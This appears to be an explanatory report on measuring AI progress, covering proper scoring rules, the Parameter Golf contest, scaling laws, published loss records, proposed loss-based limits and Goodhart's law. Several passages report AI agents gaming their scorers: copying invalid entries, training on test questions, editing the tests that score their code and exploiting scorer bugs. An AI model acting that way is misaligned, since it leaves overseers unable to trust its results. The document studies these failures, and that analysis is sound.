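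Epoch AI suggests that the unusual format may be the reason. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A program can check WeirdML V2 results as easily as those of the other measures, so if this explanation is right, a verifiable score is not enough and the model must also have practised under similar conditions. Agents in a loop like autoresearch would then have an advantage, since they can run code and try again for hours.

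But the evidence is thin. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI had limited power to detect a change of pace. Reasoning models also brought heavier reinforcement learning, more computing when answering, and written reasoning within a few months, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effects with this data. The five-attempt limit might hold models back whatever their training, because it stops them from using extra computing to try more solutions.

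Epoch AI also could not determine the rate of growth, because several other accelerating curves fitted each measure well. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check, so progress may not have sped up in other areas. The WeirdML V2 result fits the idea that reinforcement learning helps most on familiar kinds of task, but one exception among four measures cannot establish it.

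### Why log loss favours honest predictions

On average, a model gets the lowest loss by reporting the true probabilities. Many rewards lack this property.

Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected log loss is the average of −ln q(x), weighted by how often each token occurs:

expected loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits this into two parts:

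expected loss = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

The first sum is the *entropy* of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The model cannot change it. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the extra loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p.

The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z is 1. Setting z to q(x) ÷ p(x) and averaging over the tokens shows that −KL is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The extra loss is therefore zero only when q equals p for every token. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

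Now compare this with a reward of one point for naming the next token correctly. Suppose that the next token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The table shows how a model would do if it gave A various probabilities and, for the reward, also named A that often:

| Probability given to A | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.611 | 0.58 |
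| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.70 |

Predicting the true probabilities, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, gives an average loss of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the outcome. Predicting 0.9 and 0.1 raises the loss to 0.765, so overconfidence adds 0.154. The average reward, however, keeps rising as the policy puts more probability on A, so the best policy is always to name A. That is sensible if the goal is to maximise correct guesses, but the policy's output no longer shows that B occurs 30% of the time.

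The difference comes from the formula, not from reinforcement learning itself. A reward equal to the negative log loss of a stated probability would also favour honesty.

### How measured loss can fall without a better model

The proof assumes that the text is fixed, that the probabilities add up to 1, and that the model outputs them before it receives the answer. In ordinary pretraining, a model can change only its predictions, but a research agent may also be able to change the data, the tokeniser or the scoring code. The proof does not cover those changes.

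In Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI held in spring 2026, contestants competed for the lowest bits per byte on held-out web text. Their code and compressed weights had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The vast majority mentioned using coding agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed the public record in *Parameter Golf* and found that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte over six weeks.

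A change to the evaluation alone, with the same model weights, produced a gain of 0.032, equal to about a fifth of that improvement. The original code cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had almost no context at the start of each block. Contestants moved the window along 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. More context lowers the entropy part of the loss, because the next token is less uncertain when more of the preceding text is known. The rules allowed this, and it arguably measures the model more fairly, though it takes 16 times as many passes through the network.

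Changing the tokeniser can also lower the score without improving the model, because bits per byte depends on a byte count. If a bug made the code count 10% too many bytes, the starting score of 1.2244 would drop to 1.113, which is lower than the verified record after the first five days. The contest's help page, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, warns that such bugs lead to disqualification and asks contestants who change the tokeniser to prove that their score is correct.

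Test data can also leak into the model. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 of 1,478 scored entries from their analysis because they scored below 0.9, which suggested leakage. Si and colleagues found a different kind of leak several times while building their system, when a proposed change to the attention mechanism gave the model access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. With that access, a model can give the next token a probability of 1 and achieve a loss of zero. They responded by freezing the evaluation settings and making the model predict one token at a time.

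Whether an entry is valid sometimes depends on what the organisers decide to allow. In *Return to the Competition*, a contestant named Maio describes reaching 0.9642 with an n-gram cache, which stores short token sequences to help predict the next token. The organisers banned the technique retroactively on 27 March, the day Maio published an article about the result. OpenAI reports that when an entry outside the rules scored unusually well, other contestants' agents sometimes copied the idea and continued with the same invalid approach.

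### When a research scorer becomes a training reward

A program that scores research can serve as a verifiable reward with little change. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) runs the model's code on tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, and uses the grader's score as the reward. Si and colleagues rewarded accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. New benchmarks create more possible rewards because, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Autoresearch*, they provide new targets for hill-climbing.

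A flaw in the scorer is more serious when a research metric is reused as a training reward. An exploit in a research loop produces a bad script, which a reviewer can delete. Training rewards the exploit, which makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour behind it, possibly on other tasks too. If Si and colleagues had trained their model before fixing the leak, they would have rewarded it for proposing changes that reveal future tokens.

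Tian and Yang found a flaw of this kind in their own reward design. They wanted agents to work quickly, so they subtracted a charge for time:

adjusted reward = score − (going rate × time taken)

A script that crashes on its first line scores zero but takes almost no time, so it would beat any working script that scored less than usual for the time it took. Training could therefore have taught the agent to fail quickly. To prevent this, Tian and Yang counted every failed script as having used the full time limit and gave it a penalty of −10.

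The agent's behaviour followed the details of the reward, which is useful when those details are right. Once the loophole was closed, the agent learned to save time. On one MLE-Bench task, it wrote a simple script that ran in 5 seconds with a log loss of 0.469, while a model trained without the time penalty wrote one that took 13 seconds and had a worse log loss of 0.727. Across the benchmark, the time penalty improved results within a fixed time budget by an average of 19.2%, excluding the best and worst tasks.

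There is also pressure to make the scorers less exact. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) points out that running every solution is a bottleneck in this kind of training. A model that predicted the score would be faster, but its errors would add another gap between proxy and target, and too much optimisation against an imperfect reward model makes true performance worse. Developers cannot yet rely on agents to find the flaws, because Li and colleagues' HackBench test shows that current research agents are not good enough at locating hacks.

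OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how the effects of a flawed reward can spread from one model to the next, although this reward was for a playful personality rather than for research. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" style when users selected it, and the reward for this style tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

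During training, mentions of these creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI used text generated by its models as fine-tuning examples, and it later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to limit mentions of goblins.

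## Does a lower pretraining loss mean a more capable model?

Among models trained with the same recipe, those with lower pretraining loss are usually more capable, and developers rely on this when they plan expensive training runs. The relationship is weaker between models trained on different data, and pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in post-training. In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published their models' losses, so outsiders can now examine the relationship in some of the most capable systems.

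### How loss falls with size and data

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first large-scale laws for language models in 2020. They found that loss falls as a power of the training compute. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, gives the exponent as about 0.050. Under that law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

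Hoffmann and colleagues improved on this work in 2022 by testing larger models and choosing better training settings. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) gives their formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to training runs. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, roughly the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text.

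As an example, let E be 1.7, A 400, B 1,200, and both exponents one third. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from a real fit. For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^(1/3) is 1,000, so the size term is 400/1,000 = 0.4. For 27 billion training tokens, D^(1/3) is 3,000, so the data term is 1,200/3,000 = 0.4. The loss is therefore 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

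| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 billion | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 64 billion | 27 billion | 64 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 billion | 216 billion | 64 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 64 billion | 1.7 trillion | 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The second and third models use the same compute, but the third does better because it splits the increase between size and text. With a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger must be trained on about 1% fewer tokens, so the size term shrinks by about a% and the data term grows by about b%. The best split is where these two changes cancel, which happens when a × A ÷ N^a = b × B ÷ D^b. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a and b are nearly equal, so developers should increase size and text in about the same proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute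 on size, and many models of that period were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

The table also shows diminishing returns. The first 64-fold increase in compute, split evenly, lowers the loss by 0.4, and the next lowers it by only 0.2.

Within one training recipe, these forecasts can be very good. Researchers have predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens by extrapolating from experiments that used 300 times less compute. But a developer who changes the architecture, the tokeniser or the mixture of text has to fit the formula's values again. The basic formula also assumes fresh text, so it doesn't account for a model learning less and less from reading the same text repeatedly.

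### From loss to test scores

Loss can be "an imperfect proxy" for task performance, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) puts it, so Hoffmann and colleagues also checked their conclusions on tasks. Task scores have been much harder to predict than loss, especially on multiple-choice tests.

The reason lies in how the two are calculated. The loss on a correct answer depends only on the probability that the model gives to that answer. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gives to particular wrong answers. Suppose that three models face a question whose correct option is A (the numbers are invented, and the remaining probability goes to text that is not one of the options):

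| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Loss on A (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.61 | Right |
| Large, version 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.20 | Wrong |
| Large, version 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | Right |

Both large models have a lower loss than the small one, but version 1 gets the question wrong because it gives option B a slightly higher probability than the correct answer. A developer could use a scaling law to predict the 0.30 correctly and still not know which of the two large models to expect.

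Getting from loss to accuracy takes three steps. The first converts the log-probability of the correct answer into a probability. The second divides that by the total probability of the four options. The third picks the most probable option and gives one mark if it is correct and none otherwise. The log-probability of the correct answer changes smoothly with scale, but the second step brings in the wrong options, whose probabilities can rise or fall as the model grows. For instance, a larger model may get better at identifying plausible answers, which would raise the probability of a plausible wrong option as well as the right one. In the third step, a tiny change in probability, such as B falling from 0.31 to 0.29, can change the score by a whole mark. To forecast accuracy exactly, a developer would have to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question.

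Averaging removes much of this noise. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, average error over a range of tasks follows perplexity closely enough to fit a power law. Researchers can therefore forecast scores in two stages, predicting loss from compute and then the score from loss. A newer method predicts the score directly from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Among models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, the direct method extrapolates better because the two-stage method carries any error in the predicted loss into the predicted score.

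These results support using loss as a guide to average performance on many tasks when models share a training recipe. They give much less support for using it to predict when a model will pass a particular test.

### When the training data changes

Much of the progress in pretraining has come from changing the recipe, above all from using better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 pair was GPT-2's design and a set of web pages recommended by Reddit users. By 2025, the collections covered far more of the internet, and their makers used trained classifiers to choose the most useful pages. Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years.

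They compared these models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Ranking them by loss on a fixed text would have favoured some training collections over others, because a model gets a low loss on text that resembles its training data. They then asked how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent.

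Changes to the training data were the larger source of progress in this experiment, and they also make losses hard to compare. The models were tiny by commercial standards, each trained with at most 10^19 arithmetic operations. Patel and Han think that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality material too. But large developers also change their training data between generations, so their models' losses are hard to compare for the same reason.

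### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, plus an internal one, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The table gives the main values, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the losses are in nats per token.

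| Loss | Mean probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he expects |

The changes in loss look small for such a difference in ability. One reason is that most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are easy to predict, so a model can improve a great deal on the few difficult tokens without changing the average much. Another is that part of the loss is entropy that no model can remove, and nobody knows how large that part is. If it is 0.50 for OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.65, the same fall removed 58%.

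Pachocki favours loss as a measure because he thinks most other methods harness the intelligence of a good predictor. He argues that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding how AI advances, and wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

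But people have so far matched abilities to loss values only after seeing the models. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is such a prediction and will be a useful test, but a vague phrase like "transformative capabilities" makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

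### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

OpenAI's losses were nearly flat for years and then dropped. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 matched the much earlier GPT-4.5. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

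Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the earlier rate, but between five and six months at the later one. Under scaling laws, steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller reductions, which makes the speed-up more striking.

Equal drops in loss need not bring equal gains in ability, so a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that ability grows seven times faster. The steep line also covers only nine months of releases. The bend has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

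**Delayed human research.** In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the drop can be explained without a new cause. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated improvements together, and then used computing capacity it could not use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months.

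gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. It has the advantage of explaining the date of the bend as well as the flat stretch before it. It also makes a prediction: once OpenAI has used up the backlog, the loss should fall more slowly again.

If AI systems are speeding up pretraining research, the fast rate of progress should continue or increase. We cannot yet tell from OpenAI's record whether this is happening. Pachocki himself describes the avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as a future possibility, perhaps as soon as 2027. The agents' gains in the NanoGPT speedrun make it plausible that AI is helping somewhat, but the agents were working on a model thousands of times smaller than a commercial one.

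**More code in training.** OpenAI measures its loss on code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss could fall faster on this test than on other text. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, raised this objection. Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether checked a version of it in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). He measured the losses of open-weight models (which anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result was nearly the same with any of them.

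This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's private code is narrower than code in general, with its own libraries, naming habits and style. If the company added similar material to its training data in 2026, the loss on its test would have dropped further than the loss on anyone else's code.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, but Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. Every model is tested on the same sample, so an unusually easy or difficult one would raise or lower all the losses and is unlikely to bend the curve by itself. The sample's size matters more for small differences in loss, such as that between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5.

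**A new tokeniser.** OpenAI's figures may not correct for the larger vocabulary it adopted with GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it cannot have caused a drop in 2026, but it may have made the loss before then look flatter than it was. If GPT-4o's tokeniser produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, the loss per token of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 0.94, which would hide more than a year of progress at 0.022 a year. In that case, progress before 2026 was somewhat faster than it looks, and the acceleration is less than sevenfold.

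The delayed-research account currently fits the public facts best. Raschka would like to see a chart with training compute on the x-axis, which would help test this account. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI only trained with more compute, and if they lie below it, the methods or the data improved.

### Equal loss, different ability

Post-training and written reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. Two models built on equally good base models can therefore differ widely in what they can do, and the published records contain clear examples.

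Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and a comparison between loss and ability. He measured ability with AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. These figures come from a Japanese summary of his post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

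| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each measures loss on its own code. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 ECI points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The gap is also much larger than the likely measurement error. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 an ECI of 152 with an interval from 149 to 157, so a three-point difference, like the one between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet, could be measurement error.

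GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o1 and o3 both score higher, so loss alone does not rank these models by score. Unlike GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 are reasoning models.

The same figures also give some evidence that a lower loss means a more capable model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair to compare, because both answer without a long written reasoning stage, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. A single pair proves little, and the two models differ in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if pretraining and post-training both contribute to ability and loss measures only the contribution from pretraining.

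The timing of OpenAI's progress supports the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, compares each company's best ECI scores over time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while its pretraining loss stayed almost flat. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025, and the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later.

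nostalgebraist finds one speedup at each company. If the loss were the main influence on the index, OpenAI should have had another in 2026, when its loss began to fall seven times faster. None is apparent in this analysis. The data are sparse and noisy, however, and only a few models have come out since the bend, so it is too early to make much of the absence.

### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

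The examples above come from a handful of models. Ivanov estimated the size of the effect more generally, using every open-weight reasoning model for which he could find both an ECI score and the base model. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. That left 19 models, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for the different tokenisers, and fitted a linear formula:

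predicted ECI = constant + (c₁ × loss) + (c₂ × release date)

The second coefficient, c₂, estimates how much higher a model would score than another released a year earlier whose base model had the same loss. Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in the same era, and 6.9 is 52% of that, with an interval from 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress in these models would have happened even if their base models had stopped getting better at prediction, and the other half was associated with lower loss.

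The cause of the first half is less clear from this estimate, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months without lowering the loss. This includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also any effort by developers to do well on the benchmarks in the index. Some of the improvement may even come from pretraining, if developers added text that taught useful skills without helping the model predict Ivanov's test text.

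Nineteen models is a small sample, but the result was fairly stable. Minor changes to the method barely affected it. Larger changes, such as including only one company's models, had more effect, but the estimates remained compatible with 52%.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. OpenAI's figures suggest that models can sometimes improve much faster at a fixed loss. o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher, about three times Ivanov's annual rate, although AECI and ECI may not be on quite the same scale. That jump included the move to reasoning models. All 19 of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models, so his rate describes steady refinement after that move. The rate would be too low if there were another invention as important as reasoning.

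### What if loss became an agreed limit?

Pachocki wants developers to use loss for more than research. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan's post is about avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight, a concern the two companies share.

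A limit based on loss has some practical advantages. A developer with better methods can train a stronger model on the same hardware, so a limit on computing power would miss that improvement, whereas loss reflects gains from both better algorithms and more chips. A METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus made this argument for loss in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, saying that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Loss also isn't capped at 100%, as a benchmark score is, and developers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before they have taught the model to act as an agent.

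Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data and calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit for three reasons, which oaoage summarises.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.90 would have treated GPT-4o and o3 identically. If Ivanov's result applies to the leading developers, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because the half of progress that happens at a fixed loss would continue. Ivanov adds that halving the speed may still be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount. A cap would probably slow progress by less than half, since developers would move people and computing power from pretraining to whatever the cap didn't cover.

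Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the loss by altering the training mixture or the format of the test text. A company normally wants a low loss, but a cap would give it a reason to make its model look worse than it is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could otherwise be as capable as any other.

Less obvious methods are easy to construct. Suppose that a good model faces many choices between two tokens, where the first is correct 90% of the time. If it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its average loss is 0.325. If the developer halves the numbers from which the model calculates its probabilities, the probabilities flatten to 0.75 and 0.25 and the loss rises to 0.398. The model still ranks the same token first, and the developer can restore the original probabilities by doubling the numbers. The increase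 of 0.07 is about as large as the distance from 0.76 to the window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. An auditor with access to the model could undo this change by rescaling the probabilities before measuring the loss. It would be much harder to tell whether a developer had left text out of the training data to keep the loss high or for an ordinary reason.

Under a cap, the worry is that a model's loss will be higher than its knowledge requires. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that honest probabilities give the lowest loss.

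Comparing companies would also be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. A shared limit would need a test text that no developer had trained on and an agreed correction for tokenisers, which is hard to get right even for bits per byte. Alternatively, each company could set limits relative to its own past models. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that comparisons within one family of models are the most useful place to start.

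The third objection is that companies waiting at the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to gain ability. A flawed reward can shape a model's behaviour, as it did with OpenAI's goblins, so a limit meant to give safety researchers more time could shift development towards the stage where their work is most needed.

As Lorica notes, companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then apply them all once the limit was lifted. If gw is right about 2026, OpenAI's loss barely changed for about two years while research continued, then fell quickly once the company could use the results. A cap that only postponed large training runs might produce the same pattern, with ability rising fastest just after the developers had declared themselves ready.

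Kaplan would rather track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, all together. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others, and to help outside evaluators audit the companies' work. These measures relate more directly to the dangers a limit is supposed to address, and they take post-training into account. But they are slower and less exact than a loss, and a developer can take some of them only after building the model that the limit was meant to delay.

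## What happens to a proxy when it is optimised hard?

A proxy and its target usually improve together at first. With further optimisation, the proxy may keep rising while the target levels off or falls. Optimising the proxy past that point is called *overoptimisation*. Whether the target stops improving, and how soon, depends mostly on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different processes, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of them.

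### Four ways a proxy and its target come apart

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. An imperfect score equals the target plus some error, so selecting the highest score also selects for a large error. In the earlier example of an agent that ran an unchanged script 40 times and kept the best result, the apparent gain was all luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental form because it affects every inexact measure.

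*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link between proxy and target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may give its highest reward to answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

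*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the score without improving what it is meant to measure. A high score on a function-calling test normally shows that a model can call functions, because the ability produces the score. Training on the test questions raises the score directly, so a high score no longer shows that ability. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did this in PostTrainBench, apparently by accident.

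In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second party responds to the measure in pursuit of its own goals. In a well-known story that may be invented, the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. In reinforcement learning, the developer is in the position of the authorities and the model is in the position of the breeders. If the model can edit the tests that score its code, training may reinforce editing them.

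### How selection inflates a score

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and that both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average quality of candidates with score s is then

expected quality = s × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here both variances are 1, so expected quality is half the score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates therefore has an expected score of 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09.

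| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement | Quality if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, testing more candidates always improves the winner's quality, which stays at 71% of what a perfect score would achieve. But the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality grows just as fast.

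*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives an unbiased estimate of quality. In the example, that estimate is half the score. Halving every score corrects the reported result but doesn't change which candidate comes first, so choosing a better candidate requires a less noisy score.

Averaging four runs of each candidate cuts the error variance to a quarter. With a budget of 100 runs, a search could test 25 candidates four times each instead of 100 once. The winner's expected quality would be practically the same, at 1.76, but its score would overstate that quality by an average of 0.44 instead of 1.77.

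### When quality starts to fall

Quality can fall only if one of the model's assumptions fails. The error may have a *heavy tail*, meaning very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Or the error may depend on what the candidate does, so a search can find it and repeat it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the error, meaning the gap between the proxy and the true goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy too much is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

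A bug in the scoring code can produce either form. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it a score of 10, although its true quality is 0, the average. An ordinary candidate would have to be seven standard deviations above the mean to score that high, so a candidate that triggers the bug practically always wins.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Winner's expected quality |
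|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.00 |

With 10,000 candidates, the search does no better than picking one at random, which is the weak form. If candidates that trigger the bug had a quality of −1, it would do worse than random, which is the strong form. Repeated runs don't help, because the bug returns the same score every time.

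These figures assume that the search finds the bug by chance. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, so an agent that finds the bug once by luck can come to exploit it often. An agent that can read the scoring code might find the bug on its first attempt.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Testing whether a target falls as its proxy rises is expensive, because measuring the target usually takes many human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

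The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward used to update the weights. The experiments measured how far each method moved the model's answers from where they started, using the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n selection, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

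With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold reward set to zero, the results fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

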